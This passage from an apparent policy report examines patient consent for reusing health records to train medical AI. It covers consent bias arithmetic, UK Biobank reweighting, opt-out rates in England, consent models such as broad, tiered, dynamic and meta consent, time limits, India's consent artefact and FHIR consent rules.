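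Seriously ill patients may care more about research and meet recruiters more often, but some are too ill to complete a consent form. Even in Geneva, patients with dementia were less likely to sign. A developer therefore can't correct an opt-in dataset by assuming its patients are healthier or sicker than average.

Some groups tend to consent less often, regardless of their health. At Radboud, 74% of patients born in the Netherlands agreed, compared with 48% of those born in Turkey and 45% of those born in Morocco. Among patients aged 80 or over, 54% agreed, mainly because many did not respond. The hospital had offered its information only in Dutch and English, and later translated its visual guide into five more languages.

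### The arithmetic of consent bias

Consent bias can be calculated if we know who agrees. Let Y be 1 for a patient who has a disease and 0 for one who does not, and let C be 1 if her record is in the dataset and 0 if it is missing. The share of ill patients in the dataset is the average of C × Y divided by the average of C. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of Y, gives the bias:

bias = covariance of C and Y ÷ average of C

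The covariance measures how consent and illness vary together. It is the average of C × Y minus the product of the averages of C and Y. If ill and well patients agree equally often, the covariance is zero and there is no bias, however few people agree. If ill patients agree less often, it is negative and the dataset understates how common the illness is. Because the covariance is divided by the average consent rate, the same covariance produces a larger bias when fewer people agree.

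In this invented example, 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, so its true prevalence is 10%. Under an opt-in, 70% of the ill and 85% of the well agree. The dataset then holds 70 ill patients and 765 well ones, which gives a prevalence of 8.4%. Under an opt-out, 94% of the ill and 97.5% of the well stay in, which gives 9.7%.

| Invented example, true prevalence 10% | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
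| Ill patients in the dataset | 70% | 94% |
| Well patients in the dataset | 85% | 97.5% |
| All patients in the dataset | 83.5% | 97.15% |
| Covariance of consent and illness | −0.0135 | −0.00315 |
| Bias, in percentage points | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Prevalence in the dataset | 8.4% | 9.7% |

Asking more people in the same way does not correct the error. If the hospital asks a million patients, 835,000 agree, and the dataset still shows 8.4%. Chance alone would move that result by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the narrow margin of error may lead researchers to trust the wrong figure. A truly random sample of about 340 patients would, on average, come as close to the true prevalence as those 835,000 records.

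An AI model trained on the opt-in data would tend to underestimate the risk of this disease, but it might still rank patients correctly by risk. Whether the bias matters depends on how the model is used. Correct ranking may be enough to decide which scan a radiologist reads first, but a doctor who offers a drug to everyone above a 10% risk needs the percentage to be right.

### UK Biobank and the limits of reweighting

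UK Biobank, a research cohort of half a million British volunteers, shows how people who opt in can differ from the wider population. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* that 5.45% of the about 9.24 million people aged 40 to 69 who were invited joined. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. At ages 70 to 74, death rates among participants were 46.2% lower for men and 55.5% lower for women than in the general population.

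UK Biobank participants travel to an assessment centre, answer questionnaires and give samples, which is much more than a hospital asks of patients when it only wants to reuse their records. The 5.45% participation rate is therefore a poor forecast of how many patients would tick a box at reception. But UK Biobank does show that even a very large group of volunteers can differ greatly from the public. According to *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, participants' overall cancer incidence was 10% lower than the population's, and their lung cancer incidence was more than 30% lower. This difference would matter if the Dublin company used such volunteers to estimate how many tumours there will be for its detector to find in an ordinary clinic.

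Researchers can correct some of this bias by giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely join. If one in 40 people in a group took part, each participant counts as 40 people. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) calculated such weights by comparing participants with census records from the same areas. Before weighting, 4.4% of participants reported poor health, against 9.3% in the census. Weighting raised the figure to 8.5%.

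They also tested how pairs of characteristics were related. Some relationships were reversed in the raw data. For example, participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, while the census showed the opposite. Weighting removed 87% of the bias on average across one set of comparisons, but about 69% when the researchers left the two characteristics under study out of the calculation. The lower figure is a better guide to how well weighting would work for a disease that no census records.

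Weighting makes results less precise because they depend heavily on a few unusual volunteers. Van Alten and colleagues estimate that UK Biobank has the statistical power of a representative sample only 32% of its size. Weighting also cannot restore people who had no chance of being included, such as unconscious patients whom nobody asked. And it requires information about those who stayed out. In the invented example, the hospital could recover the true 10% by counting each ill patient 1/0.70 times and each well patient 1/0.85 times, but to learn those agreement rates it would have to look at the diagnoses of people who had not agreed. The Geneva researchers had this problem because hospital policy kept them from analysing the 2,761 patients who had actively refused. They could compare signers only with people who never replied.

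Some researchers think a skewed sample matters less for studying the causes of disease. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* compared the cohort with health surveys that had a 68% response rate and found that risk factors had similar relationships with death in both. Van Alten and colleagues also found that weighting made little difference to most of these relationships, but physical activity was an exception. People who did none had a death rate 34% higher than the most active in the raw data, and about twice as high after weighting. Strong effects such as that of smoking probably hold in a skewed sample, but a developer cannot know in advance which of the many weaker patterns in a health record will.

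### Staff time for one million patients

In Freiburg, explaining Germany's broad consent took an average of about 32 minutes per patient in person and 9 minutes by telephone. At that pace, asking a million patients would take 530,000 hours in person or 150,000 by telephone, which is about 330 or 94 years of work for one employee working 1,600 hours a year. Staff at the rheumatology clinic spent up to 15 minutes with each patient, so a million patients would take them at most 250,000 hours, or about 156 years of work.

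Informing patients by telephone saves less than these totals suggest. In Freiburg, 52.3% of the patients informed by telephone never returned the form, compared with two of the 42 informed in person. Posting the forms and following up on missing replies would add to the cost. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a Canadian disease register that spent a quarter of its budget on the consent process and still enrolled only 50.6% of patients.

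Radboud's approach is much cheaper, because reception staff ask patients one short question while they are already at the desk. If this took two minutes, asking a million patients would take about 33,000 hours, or 21 years of work for one full-time employee. Even so, the hospital could not afford to post forms to the roughly 15,000 non-responders who did not use its online portal, and calls to its help desk rose from about 50 a day to 300 after each email reminder. Patients also learn less from the shorter conversation, and two minutes may not be enough to explain what training an AI model involves.

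### Does medical AI need everyone's records?

Developers often want data on a whole population, as the Foresight team did. Two recent models help to test whether they need it.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models built at the software supplier Epic. Like Foresight, Comet predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. The researchers trained three models, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters, on de-identified records of 118 million patients, containing 115 billion events. The larger models generally predicted better. Across 78 tasks, Comet mostly matched or beat models built for a single task, though not for the complications of high cholesterol. In February 2026, Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* presented Curiosity, another family of models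 trained on the same collection of records.

These results show that scale helps, but not that a developer needs every patient's records. The largest Comet model had more parameters and much more training than the other two, so comparing the three does not isolate the effect of having more patients. It trained on 1.7 trillion tokens (the small units into which the software splits each record), but the whole dataset contained 151 billion, so it must have gone through the same records about eleven times.

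Waxler and colleagues found that performance follows a power law, in which each further improvement requires multiplying the resources. Losing a few percent of patients therefore makes little difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's avoidable error is proportional to the number of patients raised to the power of −0.1. Losing 5% of patients would increase that error by about 0.5%, losing 35% by about 4%, and losing 95% by 35%. Neither an ordinary opt-out nor a well-run opt-in that reached everyone would affect such a model much, but an opt-in that reached only one patient in twenty would harm it badly. The calculation assumes that the missing patients resemble the rest, and consent bias undermines that assumption.

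Delphi-2M is a much smaller model with a similar purpose. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers to predict more than 1,000 diseases. They then tested it on the records of 1.93 million Danes without changing its parameters. It was about as accurate as existing models that each predict a single disease. But it predicted diabetes less accurately than one standard blood test, which suggests that better measurements can sometimes improve predictions more than additional records.

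Volunteers can therefore supply enough data for a useful general model. Delphi-2M also improved with more training data, and its developers found that it had learned biases from the volunteers. Large datasets matter most for rare diseases. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about 1,200 times among 118 million people but only about four times among 400,000, which is too few for any training method to learn much from.

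The Dublin company needs only 200,000 chest X-rays. Three hospitals like Radboud would collect about 200,000 consents in three and a half years, but only some of those patients would have had a chest X-ray. The project would still be possible with an opt-in, but it would take longer and probably need more hospitals.

### How many people opt out

England regularly publishes a national count of opt-outs from secondary use. The other rates below come from single hospitals or studies, so they are not national rates.

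| Country and date | What people could refuse | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2016 | Secondary use, under the forerunner of the National Data Opt-Out | 2.2% |
| England, March 2025 | Secondary use, under the National Data Opt-Out | About 5.5% |
| England, 2016 | Release of the GP record, under the Type 1 opt-out | 2.6% |
| England, March 2025 | Release of the GP record, under the Type 1 opt-out | 3.3% |
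| Netherlands, before 2020 | Research at Radboud | Under 1% |
| United States, late 1990s | Research on hospital records in Minnesota | 3.2% |
| Australia, 2009 | Linking children's records in the South Australian trial | 4.4% |

The English figures come from the campaign group medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (November 2025), which draws on official statistics. It gives the latest national rate as 5.6% in one place and 5.36% in another. The Type 1 rate is less certain. The group took it from monitoring data on GP practices, but health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in April 2026 that nobody records these opt-outs centrally.

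#### The surge of 2021

Most of the rise in opt-outs in England happened within a few weeks. In May 2021, NHS Digital announced a scheme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which would collect patients' GP records in a national database. Patients had about six weeks to opt out. Campaigners and doctors objected, and the Royal College of General Practitioners warned that many practices were too busy to tell their patients about it. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that more than 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June. The national opt-out rate rose from about 2% to over 5%.

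The government postponed the scheme to September, then suspended it without setting a new date. NHS Digital promised to let patients opt out at any time and have data already collected deleted. These terms were sensible, and offering them at the start might have prevented some of the refusals.

Many people seem to have used the wrong opt-out. Only the Type 1 opt-out kept a GP record inside the practice, but its rate rose by about a quarter while the national opt-out rate more than doubled. MedConfidential attributes this to the NHS clearly advertising only the national opt-out. The surge in opt-outs therefore reflects how many people were worried enough to act, but overstates how many kept their GP records out of the scheme.

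The higher opt-out rate has also lasted. People who opt out in a panic rarely opt back in, so one badly introduced project can reduce the data available to every later one.

### Do opt-outs damage research?

Many researchers fear that refusals harm research. Lutomski and Manders warn that even a small number of refusals or missing answers can seriously bias a study or make it impossible, depending on the research question. The danger is greatest when refusals cluster. If 5% of a country opts out but half the patients with a rare disease do, a study of that disease loses half its cases. Local studies can also suffer if opt-outs are concentrated in a few practices. According to medConfidential, fewer than ten practices account for 10% of all Type 1 opt-outs in England.

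MedConfidential argues that no one has shown material damage from opt-outs. It notes that opt-out rates are similar in rich and poor areas, and that researchers using the national pandemic dataset, which left out patients with a Type 1 opt-out, did not report that the gaps had spoiled their results. It also points to the national cancer register, whose managers predicted that the National Data Opt-Out would destroy it, but this example is weak because the opt-out does not apply to the register.

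The pandemic researchers did not mention any effect, which is better evidence, though they may not have looked for one. Similar refusal rates in rich and poor areas are only partly reassuring. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* breaks refusals down by age, gender, area and deprivation, but not by ethnicity or diagnosis. It therefore doesn't show whether people with HIV or a history of psychosis refuse more often, which researchers studying those conditions would need to know.

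For common diseases, the formula supports medConfidential. If the invented disease has a true prevalence of 10%, and the 5.5% of people who opt out are twice as likely as the average person to have it, the dataset would still show 9.4%. Errors in diagnosis codes could easily be larger than that 0.6-point gap. Researchers in England also manage with much less than complete coverage. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a large database of GP records, receives no new data on patients who have registered either opt-out. Only 32% of British practices have signed up to it, and Ahmed said that it aims for a representative sample because its funding cannot support more than 35% of the population.

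On present evidence, opt-out rates like England's do little harm to studies of common conditions but may do real harm to a few studies of rare or stigmatised ones. Organisations that hold the data could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing total refusals by diagnosis and ethnic group, with small numbers hidden.

The opt-out rate may not stay near 5%. In polls cited by medConfidential, about 20% of people believe they have already opted out, and nearly half say they would opt out after hearing a neutral explanation of the current rules. Poll answers are a poor guide to behaviour, and at Radboud only 11% of those who gave an answer refused. But if the rate is low because patients don't know they can opt out, press coverage could raise it.

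### Asking everyone and including those who do not answer

A hospital can also ask every patient and include those who don't answer, as the Minnesota researchers did. Based on Radboud's figures, this would have kept 92.1% of the new patients in the dataset, compared with 65.3% under the opt-in. Both approaches would have excluded the 7.9% who refused. About eight times as many people would have had their objection respected as under the hospital's old opt-out.

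This arrangement is still an opt-out, so it needs a legal basis other than consent. It takes nearly as much staff time as an opt-in. The hospital also has to make sure that patients who don't respond have understood the question, which at Radboud would have meant translating it from the start. Where the law requires consent, or where a project uses recordings that identify patients by their voices, the hospital should include only patients who say yes and budget for the time it takes to ask.

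## Designing granular and time-limited consent

A hospital that asks patients about secondary use of their records has to decide whether to ask about one project or all future research, whether to offer a single yes or a page of choices, and whether the answer is permanent or expires. Detailed choices can help match the use of a record to the patient's wishes, but they take longer to make, and many patients who are offered them never look at them.

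### Five consent models

Under **study-specific consent**, researchers contact each patient about each project, so patients can judge its purpose and the company involved. The burden grows with the number of projects. A hospital that supplied 20 projects a year with the records of the same 100,000 patients would have to send two million requests a year. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2017) warn that people who receive too many requests start to answer out of habit, and their consent then no longer protects them.

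**Broad consent** replaces these requests with a single conversation. It requires the least effort from everyone, but the patient agrees before anyone can tell her what the projects will be, so she relies on an ethics committee or a similar body to judge them.

**Tiered consent** splits permission into separate questions that a patient answers in one sitting. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 18,212 participants in Mackenzie's Mission, a large Australian study that screened couples for the chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. An optional page had ten questions, such as whether universities, governments or companies could use participants' samples and data in later research. Only 23.5% answered any of them. The rest gave broad consent on another page.

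On the main website, 91.3% of the people who skipped the questions never opened the page containing them, which they had to reach from a menu. Different software showed the page to 86 people as a step in enrolment, and 87.2% of them answered. All 132 people who went through the forms with a member of staff also answered.

The fallback to broad consent may have given researchers more access than many participants wanted. Among those who answered, 78.2% would let universities use their data, but only 33.7% would let companies. If those who did not answer felt the same way, about 9,200 of them would not have agreed to let companies use their data. People who answer optional questions could be more selective than those who skip them, but the 132 who answered with staff beside them said yes about as often as the other respondents (69.3% of answers against 65.8%).

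**Dynamic consent**, which gives people an online account for managing their choices, tends to appeal to them in principle. The 13 consumers interviewed for *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, a Queensland study, were positive about it. But when Haas, Madelli and colleagues offered such an account to people having genetic tests for heart conditions (*Evaluation of CTRL*, 2023), only 15.5% of those invited in person and 11.8% of those invited by email registered. Most of the 91 who registered logged in once, and nobody changed an answer. The team later emailed 50 of them, who had asked to be told when their data was shared, to say that it had been, and none logged back in. Surveys found no difference in trust, knowledge or regret between users and non-users, though too few people replied to rule one out.

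Participants in CHRIS, a population study in the Italian region of South Tyrol, made their consent choices when they joined. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, report that participants answered the questions on a screen at the study centre, where an assistant could help. A film cut the time staff spent explaining the study from about 20 minutes to five, and the assistants thought that people understood the study better after watching it. More than 98% agreed to share their data with other researchers. Of 13,393 participants, 22 changed an answer between 2011 and 2018, typically within about three weeks of consenting.

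If only 22 people change their answers in seven years, a hospital could handle those changes by telephone and paper form. An expensive online account is then hard to justify if its main purpose is to let people change their minds. In *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*, Ferreira (2026) concludes that dynamic consent suits patients who actively contribute their own data, for instance through an app. In large permit-based systems such as the EHDS, he expects it to add transparency rather than replace the legal basis.

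People sometimes reconsider their choices, usually when something prompts them. In Mackenzie's Mission, 6.7% of website users who had made choices later changed at least one. About 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, so many people were probably correcting what they had entered. But 42 people changed their answers in the week after receiving their test results, and 43 did so after being warned by email that their choices would soon become final. A well-timed message may therefore help patients more than an account they can use at any time.

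**Meta consent** lets patients choose how they want to be asked for consent. For each type of data or research, they can choose to be asked before every project, to agree to broad categories of research, to agree to everything, or to refuse everything. Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danish adults from a survey panel to make these choices in a phone app. The 221 who finished took a median of 4.4 minutes. About three-quarters found the choices easy to understand, but the researchers did not test their understanding.

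In the Danish trial, 45.2% would always allow public research, but only 15.4% would always allow private commercial research, while 62.0% wanted to be asked each time about private commercial research. At that rate, a company seeking the records of a million people would have to send 620,000 requests for one project. Many people would not reply, so choosing to be asked every time could have much the same effect as refusing. The app gave users some warning of this by estimating how far their choices would limit research.

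| Project | Model | Who used it | Time | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German university hospitals | Broad, with optional parts | Number of refusals unknown | Median of 6 minutes to explain | 268 withdrawals from around 300,000 consents |
| Mackenzie's Mission, Australia | Tiered, with broad consent as the fallback | 23.5% made detailed choices | Not reported | 6.7% of website users who had made choices |
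| CTRL, Australia | Dynamic, on an optional website | 15.5% invited in person; 11.8% by email | 8 to 10 minutes for the first visit | None |
| CHRIS, Italy | Dynamic, as part of joining | All 13,393 participants | About 5 minutes with staff, plus a film | 22 people |
| Danish app | Meta | 22.1% of those invited | Median of 4.4 minutes | Not tested |

Apart from the German programme, these projects involved research volunteers or survey panel members. Patients who come to the hospital for treatment would probably take less interest in an optional page of questions.

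### Three time limits

An end date on a consent form can mean that the hospital must stop adding new records to the research collection, that researchers must stop using the records already in it, or that everyone who holds a copy must delete it. If the form says only "valid for five years", the patient may expect all three while the hospital plans only to stop adding records.

Time limits on collection, access and storage serve different purposes. Ending collection keeps a patient's old consent from covering illnesses she develops later. Ending access stops projects she can no longer keep track of. Deleting copies reduces the risk of a leak, but a developer may have a good reason to keep a locked copy after access ends, such as investigating an error that appears once doctors are using the model. None of these limits removes what a trained model has already learned from her records.

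#### The German broad consent

The Medical Informatics Initiative, a network of German university hospitals, sets separate time limits for collecting and using patient data. Under the model form in Medizininformatik-Initiative's *Mustertext Patienteneinwilligung* (2021), the hospital can collect new data for five years after the patient signs, and can store and use the data for 30 years after signing. According to a notice from the German science news service idw, Hannover Medical School applies the same periods, and one possible use of the data is for AI tools that support doctors' decisions.

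Suppose Clara signs this form at a German hospital on 1 June 2026. If she has another scan there in 2030, the hospital can add it without asking. If she comes back in 2032, it has to ask again. The data it collected in the first five years remains available until 1 June 2056 unless she withdraws her consent. If she says no in 2032, she stops only the collection of new data. She could easily think she had ended all use of her data, so staff should tell her then that she can also withdraw the old consent.

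The form lets universities, research institutes and companies apply for the data, but an ethics committee must approve each project. The hospital may charge for its costs but not sell the data. Patients can look up current studies on a website or join a mailing list that announces new ones at least a week before they use any data. Hospitals can also add a few tiered choices to the broad consent, with separate questions about insurance records, leftover tissue and blood, data from earlier treatment, and transfers to countries with weaker data protection.

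In September 2025, 33 of the 38 participating sites were using the consent (Müller and Drepper, 2025, *Aktuelle Umsetzung der Einwilligungsdokumente der MII an den Standorten*). The hospitals had reported 268 withdrawals. The accompanying chart's scale suggests about 300,000 consents in total, so roughly one patient in a thousand had withdrawn. At the 23 sites that gave a figure, explaining the form took a median of 6 minutes (range 2 to 15). The half-hour conversations in Freiburg's emergency department were therefore unusually long.

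Many hospitals were still trying the form out in a few departments, citing problems such as a lack of staff, rooms and equipment. Doctors still did much of the explaining, partly because there was nobody else to do it. No more than four sites used any given translation. The hospitals could not say how many patients had refused, because they had no usable count of how many they had asked. A low withdrawal rate is encouraging, but it may partly reflect patients forgetting what they signed.

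The first hospitals received the form in May 2020, so the earliest five-year periods began to run out in 2025. Müller and Drepper give no figures on how many patients agree a second time.

#### Why use should not lapse as often as collection

Short time limits on consent would shrink a dataset even if most patients renewed. If consent lapsed every five years and 90% of patients renewed it each time, a hospital could use only 59% of the original records after 25 years (0.9⁵). The records of people who recovered would drop out first, because hospitals most easily reach patients who come back, and these are often the sicker ones.

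Access can instead end when each project does. An English public deliberation in late 2025 and early 2026 recommended this for projects that link health records to other government data, according to NHS England's *Cohort 4 report*. The patient advocates who worked with BBMRI-ERIC want hospitals to state plainly how long they keep copies, for example as a number of years after the study ends, instead of promising to keep them for the "minimum" time.

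Reminders give patients much of the benefit of expiring consent without the loss of data, because a patient's choice stands if she does nothing. A reminder lists what she has agreed to and the steps for changing it. In a Canadian study covered by *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing*, 80% of people who gave general consent wanted to review it periodically. Since so few people log in to review their consent unprompted, the hospital should contact them.

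### India's consent artefact

India's national digital health network attaches a separate permission to each exchange of records. The permission is a signed electronic file called a consent artefact. Developer documentation reproduced in *Understanding Consents* explains how it works:

1. A doctor, hospital or other user of health data creates a request. It names the requester, the purpose, the types of record, the dates those records cover and the date by which the requester must erase its copy.
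2. The patient sees the request in an app. She can approve it, deny it or edit it first, for instance by removing a type of record or bringing the erasure date forward.
3. If she approves, the network issues the signed artefact and notifies the providers that hold her records.
4. The requester uses the artefact to fetch the records, as often as it likes until the consent expires.
5. She can revoke the consent at any time, and the requester must then delete its copies.

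In the documentation's sample request, a doctor asks for consultation notes and prescriptions from November 2020 to April 2023 to manage the patient's care, and must erase them by 20 December 2025. The request has separate fields for the dates of the records and the date of erasure, so it is clear which one an end date refers to. The network's consent manager cannot read the records it passes on, according to a government brochure, the National Health Authority's *Health Information Exchange Consent Manager (HIE-CM)*.

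The artefact is designed mainly for care. Its published purposes include public health and research on a specific disease, but not AI training. A company that needed 100,000 patients' scans would need 100,000 artefacts, and each patient would have to notice and answer the request.

It is unclear how much control patients exercise in practice. They need a digital health account, called an ABHA, to use the system, but only 35% of women surveyed at an Indian hospital knew specifically about the account (*Perceptions of Digital Health App Usage Among Women Attending Obstetrics and Gynecology*). More recently, Sharan, Singh and Singh (2026) still described patients' awareness of the account and actual registration as uncertain (*Awareness, Registration Status, and Perceived Barriers to Ayushman Bharat Health Account (ABHA)*).

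Surveys of this kind do not show how often patients edit a request before approving it, but the brochure's example suggests that it may be rare. In that example, a 60-year-old man registers at a hospital by scanning a code, and the doctor sends the request during the consultation. With the doctor waiting, most patients would probably tap "approve" without checking the erasure date. An app could help by remembering a patient's usual limits and filling them in.

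### Consent that software can read

A detailed choice is useful only if the hospital's software can apply it. Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards organisation, publishes FHIR, a common format for health data that includes a format for consent. A FHIR consent record contains rules, called provisions, that permit or deny a use. A rule can specify the purpose, recipient, type of data and period.

*Consent about AI* (2026), a blog post with draft examples, shows three ways to cover AI:

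- **By purpose.** The code MLTRAINING stands for training AI, and a rule can permit or deny it. Decision support in treatment has its own code, TREATDS, so Clara could let an AI model help her surgeon but keep her scan out of training. The rule still works when new models appear.
- **By system.** A rule can name one particular AI system. This is precise but fragile, because each new model or version would need a new rule, and a request may not reveal which system is behind it.
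- **With a condition.** A rule can permit training only on de-identified data. This currently needs an extension to the format, and the hospital should release data only to a recipient it trusts to meet the condition.

Rules based on purpose are the best default, but they depend on requesters stating their purpose honestly. The plaintiffs in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* allege that companies obtained records by misstating theirs.

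#### Testing three requests

Suppose Clara allows the hospital to supply only her medical images for AI training by public bodies, until the end of 2028. The hospital records a general refusal with one exception. The exception permits a use that meets all four of these conditions: the purpose is MLTRAINING, the data are medical images, the recipient is a public body and the date is no later than 31 December 2028.

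| Clara's condition | A public university wants head scans in March 2027 | A company wants head scans in March 2027 | A public cancer institute wants scans and doctors' notes from October 2028 to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Met | Met | Met |
| Images only | Met | Met | Met for the scans, not for the notes |
| Public body | Met | Not met | Met |
| Until 31 December 2028 | Met | Met | Met for the first three months |
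| **Result** | Supply the scans | Refuse | Supply the scans only, and end access on 31 December 2028 |

The table leaves parts of Clara's choice unclear. The university might hire a company to train the model. If that company works only on the university's instructions and keeps nothing, the hospital could argue that the recipient is still a public body, but Clara may have meant to keep companies out altogether. Someone also has to maintain a list of public organisations, because the software cannot identify them on its own.

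The end date is ambiguous too. The hospital must stop giving access then, but it is unclear whether the university must delete its copies or whether Clara's permission covers a scan she has in 2027. FHIR lets a rule specify the dates of the records it covers separately from the dates on which the rule applies, so the hospital can state in the consent record whether new scans are included. It should cover the deletion of copies in its agreement with the university.

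Choosing "images only" may also make Clara's scans less useful for training than she expects. Training a model to detect tumours usually requires labels showing which scans contain one, and that information is in the reports she withheld. The university could pay radiologists to mark the scans again, but a small project might leave hers out. A consent page could explain this next to the option, or offer "images and the diagnosis, but no other notes".

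### The English deliberation

NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025) reports on a three-part public deliberation, held in England in 2025, about what choices people should have over their health data. The main group met for 18 hours over five workshops and heard from doctors, researchers and privacy groups. It began with 123 people and ended with 106. The second part was interviews and small-group discussions with 72 people from communities that such exercises often miss. The third was an online survey of a representative sample of 2,006 people.

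The workshop participants wanted to keep an opt-out rather than an opt-in because they thought an opt-out best balanced individual choice against the common good. Most people in the interviews and small groups agreed, provided that the NHS told the public about the choice clearly and honestly. The survey did not include this question, so the preference comes only from people who had spent time learning about the subject.

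Participants found the present mixture of opt-outs confusing and wanted to make their choice in one place. In all three parts of the exercise, they supported a simple overall choice, with more detailed options for those who want them. Those in the workshops and interviews also wanted the NHS to remind everyone from time to time whether they had opted out. NHS England notes that the detailed options still need testing with the public.

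The workshop participants also recommended ending the opt-out for data used to plan and improve NHS services, a use that 77% of them considered acceptable. They wanted to keep the opt-out for research, largely because companies might profit from the research. About a quarter saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-out at all, since the NHS is free for everyone at the point of care.

People in the interviews and small groups were more sceptical. Transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse particularly feared that others could use even de-identified data against them. Some accepted the change for planning if there were safeguards, and others did not. Participants also noticed that planning and research often overlap, which is a practical problem for the proposal because a hospital could avoid an opt-out by labelling a research project as planning. For example, an AI model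 that predicts which patients will miss appointments could plausibly be either.

These recommendations are not yet policy. The *Cohort 4 report*, last edited in July 2026, describes the health department as still considering them.

### How many choices to offer

The EHDS lets each country decide how specific a patient's refusal can be. Misek and colleagues list the main options: patients could refuse all secondary use, or refuse it only for certain types of data, data holders or purposes. They recommend a limited set of choices that reflect real differences in sensitivity and public expectations. They warn that too few choices could weaken trust and too many could cause confusion, "decision fatigue, and low engagement".

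They also say that a country that lets patients refuse by purpose should use the same categories as the regulation and permit applications, or nobody will know which refusals apply to a project. Countries have not agreed on how specific refusals can be, so Clara might be able to exclude companies in one member state but find only an all-or-nothing choice in another. Opting back in also makes available the data recorded while a patient was opted out, which patients may not expect.

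The Australian trials only partly support the warning about fatigue. In the CTRL pilot, more than 90% of those who registered completed all the questions, and nobody asked for less contact. But those who registered were a small, motivated minority. In Mackenzie's Mission, the larger problem was that most people never reached the page. A hospital can correct that by putting the questions where patients will see them, but if every patient must answer them, each extra question adds time at the reception desk.

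Each extra question also multiplies the number of answer combinations that software has to handle. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations, while the ten questions in Mackenzie's Mission, which each allowed yes, no or unsure, have 59,049.

Many of the ten questions also drew similar answers. Support for use by universities and by non-profit organisations was almost identical, at 78.2% and 78.0%, and support for general research and for medical research was close, at 79.8% and 82.2%. The large gap was between companies and the universities and non-profits. In the Danish results, the share who wanted to be asked every time also varied more across types of research (30% to 62%) than across types of data (34% to 44%). People seem to care more about who uses their data and why than about which part of the record it comes from.

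The evidence therefore supports one overall choice that everyone sees, with two or three optional choices beneath it. The first optional choice should cover use by companies. The second could reasonably cover genetic data, because they also reveal something about relatives, although the Danish participants were no more protective of data from samples than of their ordinary records. A third could cover use outside the country or region, which the Danish participants were also wary of. No trial has compared three choices with ten, so the exact number is a judgement.

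If patients could choose separately whether to share their records with companies, and answered as the Australians did, a public university could use about 78% of the records but a company only about 34%. The drawback is that the Dublin company would need more than twice as many hospitals as the university to collect the same number of X-rays. But under an all-or-nothing choice, some of the people who object only to companies would refuse to share with anyone, and the university would lose their records as well.

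It is still unknown whether AI training deserves its own consent choice. None of these projects reported asking about it separately from other research, so it is unclear how many patients would treat the two differently. The FHIR code makes a separate choice easy to record. A hospital that wants to offer one could first show the extra question to a random half of its patients, to see how many use the option and whether the question makes them more likely to refuse research altogether.

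## Informing patients, recording refusals and enforcing them

Suppose it is 2029 and Clara wants to keep her head scan out of AI training, so she opts out of secondary use under the EHDS. Her refusal works only if other people complete a chain of steps, most of which she cannot see:

1. An authority or a doctor tells her that she can refuse.
2. She finds a channel for refusing, such as a website or a paper form.
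3. Someone checks her identity.
4. Someone records the refusal in a register or on a local list.
5. The clinic and the hospital that hold her records learn about it.
6. They remove her records from a dataset before releasing it.
7. She receives confirmation.

Misek and colleagues describe a similar series of steps and leave each country to decide who carries out each one. If any of the first six steps fails, the company may get Clara's scan, and she will probably never find out.

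### Telling patients

To inform patients, an authority can write to everyone, put leaflets in clinics, show a message in a patient app or rely on the news. Relying on the news is the cheapest option and the worst. Understanding Patient Data (2026) commissioned an analysis of 1,329 British media articles about health data, in which consent and opt-outs were the most one-sided theme, with 93% of coverage negative. Stories about risks reached about 110 times as many people as stories about benefits.

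Given these figures, an authority might be tempted to campaign for its scheme. Rossi (2026) shows in *Striking a balance between encouraging the sharing of health data* how easily wording can steer people. Her invented notices include one warning patients that "people will die" if they opt out and another promising that opting out will keep their data more secure. The EDPB calls this kind of pressure "emotional steering" and treats it as deceptive design.

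Misek and colleagues want patients to receive neutral information, and they reject the idea that patients who understand the scheme should be less likely to refuse. But they also suggest telling people that widespread refusals can slow scientific progress, which is not entirely neutral. As a compromise, they propose keeping the opt-out page factual and explaining the benefits of research elsewhere.

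That division is reasonable. An opt-out protects people whose records an authority uses without asking, so an authority that persuades them not to opt out weakens its own safeguard. But patients also need to know how refusals would hinder research. In a neutral notice, the authority could tell Clara that companies may apply to use her records, and that refusing will not affect her care but will leave researchers with fewer records to learn from.

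The notice also has to be correct. Rossi's sample text dates the change to March 2027 and says that patients who don't opt out "will be considered to have agreed". But the opt-out starts in 2029, and a patient who doesn't respond has not agreed. *Care Everywhere Refusal (“Opt-out”)*, a form used by the New York State hospital group UR Medicine, is a better model. It states, "We are sharing your information now", and warns that refusing will not remove data already shared.

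### Channels and identity checks

A website is usually the quickest way to refuse, and it can show a patient her current choice. But Rossi cites 2023 figures showing that 32% of Europeans lacked basic digital skills, and asks what happens if these are the people who never opt out. Telephone lines, paper forms and help at a clinic reach more of them, although staff then have to type in each refusal and may make mistakes.

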